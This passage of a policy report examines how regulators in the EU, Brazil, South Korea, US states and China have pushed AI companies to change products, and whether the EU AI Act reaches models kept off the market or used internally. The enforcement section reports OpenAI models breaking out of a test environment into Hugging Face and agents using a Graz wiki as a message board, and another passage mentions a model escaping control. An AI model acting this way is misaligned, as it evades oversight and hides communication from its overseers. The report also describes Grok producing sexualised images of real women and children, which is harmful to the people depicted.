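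In the meantime the DPC had asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which it issued in December 2024. Meta revised its plan, announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and began training on 27 May. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what it had changed by then:

- clearer notices, sent to every user, and more time to respond to them;
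- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and in every European country;
- steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on both the training data and the model's output;
- new versions of its legal and risk assessments.

Meta's basic approach did not change. It had already planned in 2024 to notify people and let them object, and it still trained on adults' public posts unless they objected, without first asking for consent. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore seems to give the regulators too much credit when it writes that the conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". The filters are the most substantial addition because they protect people who never see a notice, but the DPC doesn't say how much data they removed.

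An objection also has limits. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2025) explained that if a friend posts something about you, the friend's objection counts, not yours. People without a Meta account can object to the use of data from elsewhere on the internet, but they must fill in a more detailed form and supply supporting documents. People who object can still use Meta AI.

Brazil reached a similar settlement with Meta much faster. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data or face a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it did not comply. In response, Meta switched off the generative AI tools it already offered in Brazil. On 30 August the ANPD let training resume under a plan submitted by Meta. The company would tell users about the training by email and in its apps, simplify its objection form, open it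 to people without accounts, and exclude the data of under-18s until the ANPD decided whether Meta could use it. Meta launched Meta AI in Brazil in October.

The company had similar plans in Brazil and the EU, and both regulators obtained better notices and an easier way for people to object. The suspension of training lasted 59 days in Brazil and 347 in the EU. In the extra time, the DPC also obtained filters and an opinion that applies to every AI developer in Europe, which the ANPD did not. But most of the protection that individuals can see was available within two months. This supports the complaint that European regulators answer too slowly more than the one that they ask for too much.

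### DeepSeek left Italy and negotiated with South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, responded to two regulators in opposite ways. When the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data it collected and where it stored the data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By then, the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. The Garante imposed a ban on 30 January, which was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, which calls it the most visible example of what such authorities can do.

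The Garante kept DeepSeek's app out of Italian app stores, but it did not get the company to change anything. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so an Italian company could still run one on its own computers.

In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had given too little consideration to local privacy law and appointed a representative there. On 15 February 2025 it suspended new downloads of its app on the advice of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission, though existing users could keep using it. The Commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including prompts sent to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts in April. It also published a privacy policy in Korean, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and introduced an age check.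 Downloads resumed on 28 April.

DeepSeek may have cared more about Korean customers, but the two regulators also offered it different things. The Korean commission set out what DeepSeek had to do to return to the app stores and let existing users stay, which gave the company a user base to protect. DeepSeek had first told the Garante that there was nothing to negotiate, so giving Italians a privacy notice under the GDPR would have meant conceding that the law applied to it. That would have exposed it to authorities in every other EU country.

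### Grok's training data and its images

X kept its chatbot Grok available in Europe during a dispute over training data. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took X to court, the first time a lead authority had sought an urgent order against an AI developer. The case ended in September, when X gave a permanent undertaking not to train Grok on Europeans' public posts.

X's undertaking covered only posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into how X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which suggests that the undertaking had not settled the matter.

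Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general both opened investigations.

On 14 January X said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. X said it would also block the generation of new images of real people in such clothing, but only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had given them assurances.

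The second limit is a geofence that blocks one kind of output only in countries with a law against it. It doesn't protect a woman in a country without such a law, even if the person making the image lives next door. When another country passes a law, X has to extend the block there, but it doesn't have to change what Grok does elsewhere. The worldwide limit on editing is better evidence that regulators in some countries can protect people in others. But X was also facing public disgust and nervous advertisers, along with investigations on several continents, so the limit can't be attributed to any single regulator. Journalists also found that Grok's separate app and website would still make such images after the announcement.

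### What regulators won

The table compares the cases. "Time out" means how long the product, or the disputed use of data, was suspended or delayed.

| Case | Regulator's demand | Time out | Main changes | Where they applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data until OpenAI met seven conditions | Four weeks | Notices, objection form, age declaration, history switch | Age declaration in Italy; form across Europe; switch worldwide |
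| Bard, EU, 2023 | Explain how Bard would comply with the GDPR | About a month after the planned launch | Clearer notices, control over human review, a later report | Not disclosed |
| Meta AI, EU, 2024–25 | Delay training on public posts | Nine months for the assistant, eleven for training | Notices, easier objection form, data and output filters | Notices and form in Europe; filters not disclosed |
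| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Stop training on Brazilians' data | Two months for training | Notices, easier objection form, minors' data left out | Brazil |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Stop processing Italians' data | Still out in March 2026 | None known | – |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Bring data handling into line with Korean law | Ten weeks, new downloads only | Korean privacy policy, training opt-out, age check, end of one data transfer | Mainly South Korea |
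| Grok's training data, EU, 2024 | Stop training on Europeans' posts | None for Grok | Undertaking not to use certain posts | Posts by people in the EU and EEA |
| Grok's images, several countries, 2026 | Stop sexualised images of real people | Twelve days in Malaysia, three weeks in Indonesia | Limits on editing and generating images | Editing worldwide on X; generation only where illegal |

In five of the eight cases, the company told people more about what it did with their data and gave them some new control over it. In three, it added age checks or limited the use of children's data. Companies can mostly make these changes in one country or region without making them elsewhere, and they usually did so. The two clearest worldwide changes are ChatGPT's history switch and Grok's editing limit, and in both cases the company had reasons to act besides the regulator's demand.

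Much less changed inside the models. Meta's filters changed one model's training data and X's undertaking removed some posts from Grok's, but both were meant to protect privacy. The limits on Grok's images were the only change aimed at harm that a model's output does to other people. X described them as technical measures on its service and did not say that it had retrained the model. No company in the eight cases publicly agreed to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, or to delay its release until such tests were complete.

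The regulators in these cases had hardly tried to change more than the surface of a product, so the cases are weak evidence that their leverage stops there. Seven of the eight disputes were about data protection, and a data protection authority has no mandate to examine whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon. It asks for notices and objection forms because the GDPR and similar laws entitle people to them. Apple's disputes with the European Commission were similar, because the Commission was enforcing a competition law and so made demands about access for rivals. Enforcement of the AI Act's safety rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and by then all of these products except DeepSeek's app in Italy had arrived or returned.

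The length of an absence may also affect how much a company changes. Most of these absences lasted between two weeks and three months, which is long enough to rewrite notices. Retraining or thoroughly testing a large model could take longer, and a regulator that insisted on it would have to defend the product's absence to the public until the work was done. The DPC held out for almost a year over Meta's training, and that is the EU case with the deepest changes. This is only one case, but it suggests that regulators who want more than a notice should expect a longer wait.

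### The changes that leave no gap in the market

All eight cases became visible because something went wrong between a company and a regulator. If a company changes its product quietly and launches on time, outsiders see no delay. The DPC says that a number of companies added safeguards before they launched in the EU, and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes such early intervention as part of how the DPC works. GovAI found that nine in ten models had reached the EU without delay, and some of their developers may have already made the changes the regulator wanted.

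LinkedIn is one publicly known example. In March 2025 it told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to start training its AI models on Europeans' data in November. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), the company then agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, do more to exclude under-18s, and filter out sensitive material such as posts in trade union groups. Training started on schedule, and nobody in Europe lost access to anything. Yet LinkedIn cut back its training data more clearly than most of the companies in the table. A study limited to withheld products would miss this case and make regulators look weaker than they are.

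The table is also biased in the other direction, because it omits the many developers that launch in Europe without consulting anyone, change nothing and meet no objection from regulators. Outsiders cannot tell which of LinkedIn's concessions it would have made anyway. A company that expects to bargain may ask for ten years of posts when it needs five, then present dropping the other five as a concession.

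A company can make every change a regulator recommends and still lack legal certainty. The DPC wrote that it had "not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of the data. It said only that it saw no need to intervene for the time being, and it required a further report within five months of the start of training, as it had required one from Meta. Such talks make a fine less likely but do not rule it out, because courts and other authorities can still take a different view of the law and users can still complain.

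## Whether small markets and single states have the same leverage

LinkedIn cut back its training data to satisfy a regulator whose decisions affect about 450 million people. A small country or a single American state might win much smaller concessions, since Bradford's first condition for the Brussels effect is a market too large for companies to avoid. But size is not the only factor, because DeepSeek changed its app for South Korea and not for Italy, which has more people. American states can help show what else matters, because they differ in size and law but share a language and are served mostly by the same companies.

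### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

In January 2018 the Google Arts & Culture app became a hit because it could match a selfie with a face in a work of art. The feature did not work in Illinois or Texas, which the law firm Proskauer (2018) linked to the two states' biometric privacy laws. Google had not announced the exclusion. Matthew Kugler, a law professor in Chicago, told KERA News (2018) that people were finding out when they tried to use the feature.

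Illinois's 2008 law requires a company to get people's written consent before scanning their faces. A 2009 Texas law requires consent to collect such data and, as KUT explains, to sell it. Washington state passed a biometric law in 2017, but the selfie feature seemed to work there, according to Hyperallergic's *Why Google’s Art Selfie App Doesn’t Work in Texas and Illinois*. Washington's definition excludes data that a company generates from a photograph, so the wording of the laws explains Google's choice better than the size of the states.

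In May 2022 Meta switched off face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas (Axios, *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois*, 2022). Meta denied that either state's law covered them. It said it wanted to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation" (The Texas Tribune, *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can't access some face filters*, 2022). Meta had already settled a case over Illinois users' face data for $650 million, and Texas had sued it that February (Vanian, *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the 'most intimate data'*, 2022).

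The Illinois case may also have affected people elsewhere. Later in 2021, the year of the settlement, Meta stopped recognising faces in Facebook photos for all its users. But it was under pressure from regulators and campaigners in many places, so the decision can't be attributed to Illinois alone. When Meta began testing facial recognition again in 2024, it left out both states.

More recent AI features are missing from the same places. In 2025 Google confirmed, without giving a reason, that people in Texas and Illinois could not edit pictures in Google Photos by describing the change they wanted, according to Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*. Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, offers a feature that recognises familiar faces in the United States and Canada, except in Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon, "due to specific legislation". Ring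 withholds it both from Texas, which has more than 30 million people, and from Portland, which has roughly 650,000.

A company may withhold a feature from a state because winning a lawsuit would cost more than the feature earns, even if the feature is legal. Meta had switched off filters that it said were legal. EFF, a digital rights group, therefore went too far when it took the exclusion of Illinois and Texas as a strong sign that Ring's feature could not survive legal scrutiny there.

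### Why a bigger market can be a worse one to enter

In Illinois, people can sue a company that mishandles their biometric data for $1,000, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Let *n* be the number of users in the state, *u* the profit from each, and *f* the damages owed to each if the company loses a case that covers them all. The earlier test for entering a market, *V* > *C* + *pF*, becomes *nu* > *C* + *pnf*. Dividing by *n* gives

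*u* > *C*/*n* + *pf*.

Market size affects only how many users share the fixed cost. Suppose a feature earns $2 per user, compliance costs $5 million, and the company has a 1 per cent chance of losing in court.

| Users | Damages per user | Profit before costs | Compliance | Expected damages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $2m | $5m | $1m | −$4m |
| 12 million | $100 | $24m | $5m | $12m | $7m |
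| 1 million | $1,000 | $2m | $5m | $10m | −$13m |
| 12 million | $1,000 | $24m | $5m | $120m | −$101m |

With damages of $100, the company should launch in the larger state and skip the smaller one. With damages of $1,000, it should skip both, and it would lose far more in the larger one. This helps explain how Illinois can influence companies as much as a state several times its size.

High damages do more to keep a feature out of a state than to improve it. A state that wants a compliant version could keep the damages and reduce *p* by spelling out what a company has to do. A contributor to camera maker Wyze's customer forum made this point in *Friendly Faces*, predicting that Wyze would turn on face recognition in Texas if the law clearly protected it from liability.

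Even under clearer rules, Google could not easily get consent from everyone in a photo, because the people pictured are often not the ones who accepted its terms, as 9to5Google points out. For a photo library, a duty to obtain everyone's consent may come close to a ban.

A state can also have leverage without private lawsuits. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and no attorney general had sued anyone under it when Google left Texans out of its selfie feature in 2018. The threat of enforcement is more credible now. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion, and Google paid $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over face and voice data, according to DIY Photography's *Google Pixel 10 Ask Photos Feature Blocked in Texas and Illinois*.

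The companies also gave up very little. Ring can still sell doorbells in Illinois, and Google Photos works there without the editing tool. DIY Photography notes that people can make the same kind of edits in Google's Gemini app. Competition gives the companies little reason to reconsider, at least for home cameras. Wyze excludes the same four places as Ring, so a Texan who wants a camera that recognises faces gains nothing by switching between them.

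### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

The biometric laws let companies scan faces if they follow the rules. In August 2025 Illinois went further with AI therapy. According to the wording quoted by AEI, an American think tank, its law bans companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A state agency enforces the ban with fines of up to $10,000, The Express Tribune reports.

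Slingshot AI, which markets its chatbot Ash as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois. It told them "misguided legislation" was to blame and urged them to email their legislators, according to Fortune (2025). This looks like a campaign against the law, but the law also prohibited what the company was selling.

It had little to lose in Illinois. In an open letter published by Cities 92.9, a local radio station, an Ash user put the number of people in the state who had used it at about 1,500. If every one of them had paid $10 a month, Slingshot would have earned $180,000 a year, which 18 maximum fines would have wiped out. But a small market was not the only kind Ash left. In January 2026 Slingshot also withdrew it from the UK, which has more than five times as many people as Illinois, citing concerns that it might break regulations there, according to Aguilar (2026),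 in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*

Earkick, a rival, stayed in Illinois. Newsday reports that its website used to describe its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and now calls it a "chatbot for self care". Earkick could easily change its description, whereas Ash had built its whole identity around therapy. Illinois regulators can learn little from the new wording about whether the chatbot behaves any differently.

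A ban and a burdensome duty can look the same from outside, because in both cases the product is missing. PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos* (2025) called Google's editing tool "illegal" in two states in its headline, although Google had chosen not to offer it there and had not said why. Snopes' *Did Texas Ban Instagram Filters?* rated a similar claim about Meta's filters mostly false, because Meta had disabled them more or less voluntarily. The difference matters when judging a law. A ban is meant to remove a product, so Ash's departure shows Illinois's law working as written. But if lawmakers wanted people to have face filters with proper consent, they did not get what they wanted when the filters were disabled.

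Even lists of bans can include laws that allow the product. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) includes Tennessee, but Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a Tennessee law that only prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. A company could obey that law by changing a few words. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, including Utah, where a chatbot may offer support if it reminds users that it is a machine.

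A state can also keep a product out without reducing the risk that prompted the ban. Ash's supporter complained that Illinois would block tools designed with professionals while leaving general chatbots alone. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* makes a similar point. If someone who can't use Ash asks ChatGPT for the same help, the harm that worried legislators may still occur, through a product with fewer safeguards.

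### Companion chatbots and states acting together

Most of the newer state laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws differ in detail but commonly require companies to disclose that users are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a stricter law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features for children from January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that penalties could include shutting the chatbot down.

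No companion app appears to have publicly left a state over these laws, though nine of the twelve that Tobey and colleagues compared don't take effect until 2027. Companies have a reason to stay, because the laws cover the whole product and a company that leaves a state gives up all its revenue there. They can also meet many of the duties cheaply with notices and software settings.

A state's leverage also depends on the size of the company. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports that New York's earlier companion law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A violation that lasted all year could cost about $5.5 million, which would hardly affect OpenAI but could ruin a small app. Orrick reports that newer chatbot laws let private individuals sue. If damages add up for each user, small developers may start to leave states, as Ash did.

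Larger companies can also try to shape the rules. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A company that succeeds can stay in the state without changing those products, and outsiders won't see any feature missing.

States can make up for their size by acting together, since a company could avoid one state but not 40. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a joint notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a popular companion chatbot, asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). But the federal government can weaken states' leverage. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department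 to set up a task force to curb state regulation of AI, according to the ABA Journal.

### California as a home and as a market

California is home to several leading AI companies as well as 39 million potential customers. In 2024 its legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing, because it applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based.

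Wiener's reply points to the difference between where a company is based and where it sells its products. If a company moves its offices to Texas, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but its rules still apply to what the company sells to Californians. OpenAI had warned that people might leave the state, not that it would withhold its products there. The warning could still influence politicians, as Lindblom's account of business power predicts.

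Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower safety law for frontier models, then a companion chatbot law that, as Morrison Foerster explains, applies to anyone serving Californians, wherever they are based. In September 2026 he signed another law, which Levy says requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco throughout. This suggests that the talk of leaving was a poor prediction, but it may still have had an effect, since the safety law that passed was milder than the one Newsom vetoed.

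A company's home state also has powers that other states where it sells its products lack. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general oversees charitable assets in the state. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. The attorney general let the restructuring proceed in October, after OpenAI agreed to safety conditions and committed to staying in the state. Illinois has no comparable power over a company that only has customers there.

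### China's approval before release

China has a very large market, and a company generally can't offer a chatbot to the public there until officials have assessed and registered it. European regulators mostly lack this power to block a product before launch. MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) explains that Apple could not bring its AI features to China until it had a partnership with the Chinese company Alibaba and regulators' approval.

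Apple received initial clearance for Apple Intelligence in China in July 2026 but needed further clearance before it could launch, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said in October the features had been approved. Apple released the third beta of iOS 27.3 on 1 December and planned the full release for later that month, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). Chinese iPhone owners will have waited over two years longer than Americans for the features, while Europeans waited about five months longer.

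They will also get fewer features. The first release includes about 18, according to China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026), but not Siri AI. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen model will handle some Siri requests and help with writing. Apple has therefore let another company's AI into its phones in China, but it is still resisting the European Commission's terms for opening them to rival assistants in Europe.

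Market size can't explain why Apple gave way in China first, because Europe is a huge market too. Competition may explain part of it. According to China Daily, China is Apple's second-largest market and phone makers there are scrambling to release AI devices, so Apple risks losing phone sales as well as whatever the AI features would earn. But Apple also has strong competitors in Europe, including Samsung. What each regulator demands probably matters more. Apple can use Qwen in China without changing iPhones elsewhere. If it opens the iPhone to rival assistants in Europe, though, other governments may ask for the same. Apple also has little chance of persuading Chinese officials by turning its customers against them.

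OpenAI and Anthropic keep their services out of China for their own reasons. OpenAI doesn't support mainland China, and in 2024 it began blocking API access from there. In 2025 Anthropic, citing national security, extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, even those operating elsewhere. China also blocks ChatGPT. Either OpenAI's restrictions or China's block would keep ChatGPT out, so its absence doesn't show what it would cost OpenAI to follow Chinese rules.

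The Chinese government can easily tolerate that absence because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other local developers offer their own chatbots. A small country with no such developers would miss ChatGPT much more, and OpenAI would give up less revenue by leaving. That makes it harder for the country's government to insist on an expensive change.

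## Whether safety rules reach models that are kept off the market

China can do without ChatGPT because local developers offer substitutes, but keeping a model out does not protect a country from what people do with it elsewhere. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models have the same weakness because they apply to models sold in the EU, even though lawmakers were worried about harms that could spread from any country.

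### What brings a model under the Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which the legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, defines as making a model available in the EU for the first time. A developer makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

Extra safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach that total in under 12 days. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* about its guidelines, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the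 developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most capable.

The developer of such a model has four extra duties, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
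- protect the model and the computers that hold it against intruders.

These duties begin well before a launch. The Commission's 2025 guidelines date a model's life from its first large pre-training run, the long opening stage of training, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that the model will cross it. But the Commission describes this as a duty to report models that will be sold in the EU. A developer that has not decided where to sell can train for months before it is clear whether the European rules apply.

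The table shows how the guidelines and the Act seem to treat a model above the threshold.

| What the developer does | Do the safety duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to anyone in the EU | Yes |
| Gives access to a few approved customers in the EU | Probably, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers |
| Sells only abroad, where a customer builds the model into a product for the EU | Yes, unless the developer clearly excluded that use, in which case they pass to the customer |
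| Uses the model only internally, to run a service for Europeans | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Uses the model only internally, for research outside the EU | Disputed |
| Sells the model abroad and keeps it out of the EU altogether | No |

A developer that excludes the EU can pass the duties to a company that did not train the model, has never seen its training data and may be unable to fix its faults. Meta's Llama licences might not have passed on the duties, because they let foreign companies sell products built on the models to Europeans.

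The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) calls this a "double blind spot", because the Act's protections then cover neither armed conflict nor domestic surveillance.

### Trusted access and versions of the same model

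Trusted access means releasing a model only to organisations that the developer or a government has approved. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives three examples from early 2026: GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos. A developer that approves even one Spanish bank as a paying customer has probably placed its model on the EU market. It can stay off that market, and so avoid the Act, by approving only organisations outside Europe, such as American banks, even if the programme is meant to help defenders find security holes before criminals do.

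A developer may find it harder to keep one version of a model outside the Act while selling another in Europe. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use, unless another company changes it substantially. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in June 2026. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes it as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5. If both came from the same pre-training run, selling Fable in Europe might bring Mythos under the safety duties too. The Commission has not publicly applied its guidelines this way. If it did, withholding only the strongest version would be a much less effective way to avoid the rules.

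### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, is the hardest case. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer can use an unreleased model to write code, look for security flaws or help design the next model. A model that misbehaves while doing this work may have access to the company's computers and the weights of its other models.

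Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers much of this. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union". An AI system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface and access to files. Staff rarely use a model on its own, so a coding agent in an AI developer's Dublin office would count as a system in service.

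However, the safety duties apply to models, and for models the Act mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo relies on the preamble to fill this gap. Under *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise limits the exception to models without systemic risk.

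There are good objections to this reading. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let recitals override them, and the article on scope does not mention putting models into service. Under recital 97, the duties start when a developer places a model on the market and do not cover models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. A developer could argue that an agent helping its researchers fits that description.

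Much then depends on what counts as research. The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption covers very little of what AI companies do, because they mostly do research to make products. He compares the AI Act with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A company could instead cite the preamble to the GDPR, which recommends interpreting scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work.

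Even if Pistillo is right about research, his argument is strongest for use inside the EU. A developer that runs an unreleased model only in San Francisco is not using it "in the Union". The Commission's guidelines would still cover the model if the company needed it to provide a service to Europeans or if it affected their rights, for example by deciding which European accounts to suspend. They are much less likely to cover a model used only to design its successor. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026), a contributor to the legal site Lawfare, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. That is sensible advice, but a regulator would need to be more certain that the rules apply before it tried to fine a company.

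### What companies signed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three. Meta refused, PPC Land reported, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that the copyright provisions went too far and that other parts would harm innovation.

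Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer that rejects a chapter has to show by other means that it meets the corresponding duties, and should expect more scrutiny. Even so, xAI's decision to accept only the safety chapter is consistent with GovAI's finding that rules on data have delayed more models than rules on safety. If developers mind safety duties least, those duties are also less likely to keep models out of Europe.

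Most of what signatories promise in the safety chapter would be difficult to do for Europe alone. They agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer that sells the same model everywhere can hardly make a different judgement for each country. Signatories also have to decide who in the company owns each risk, who monitors it and who checks their work, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These are changes to the company itself, so they apply wherever it sells.

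Through the code, the AI Office can even learn something about models that a company keeps to itself. For each model they sell, signatories have to tell the office how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including any plans to use other AI models in that work. If one of those other models is unreleased, the office should learn of it. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

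But the signatories were already doing much of this. Anthropic published its policy for testing dangerous abilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force. Meta, which refused to sign the code, published its own safety framework in February 2025. The companies knew that European rules were coming and may have hoped to influence them, but they also had other reasons, such as staff concerns and pressure from the British and American governments. Worldwide testing of models is therefore weak evidence for the Brussels effect.

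The Act may have more effect on what companies do next. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A signatory that did this would now have to explain the change to the AI Office, at least for models it sells in Europe. This protection is also limited, because the company itself first judges whether a risk is acceptable.

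### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and order developers to reduce risks or fine them. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the office informally, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

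Incidents inside AI companies were the more serious test. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In early September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but did not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, which would be hard to reconcile with reporting "without undue delay".

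On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first trial of the rules. Up to early December, the EU's reported steps were questions, tests and warnings.

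OpenAI filed its report and ENISA got access, which shows that developers answer the Commission when it asks about models they may not be selling in Europe. But they may not have been legally required to. The Commission's authority over each incident could depend on which versions of the models were available in the EU, and it declined to say which were. A company with a large European business also has good reason to cooperate even when it thinks the law doesn't require it to.

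The threat of a recall is weaker than it sounds, because a recall removes a model from the European market, which a developer does voluntarily when it withholds one. OpenAI would lose its European revenue from the model but could still run it in California, and an agent running there can reach a wiki in Graz as easily as one running in Vienna. A fine can be more persuasive. The Commission can fine a developer for neglecting the safety duties, but only after establishing that those duties applied to the model. It can also impose a fine for incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

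### Harms that cross borders

Besides cyberattacks, the safety duties address other dangers that can cross borders. Someone who used a model to make a pathogen on another continent could start an epidemic that reached Europe within days. A model that escaped its developer's control could cause harm in Europe over the internet, even if it had no customers there.

Withholding can even make Europeans less safe, because defenders lose the model too. Suppose that criminals around the world use a model for 200 cyberattacks a year on European targets, a tenth of them launched from within the EU. If European defenders have the same model, they can stop 30 per cent of the attacks, so 140 succeed. If the developer keeps the model out of Europe and no European attacker gets around the block, the number of attacks falls to 180, but defenders without the model stop none of them, so successful attacks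 rise from 140 to 180.

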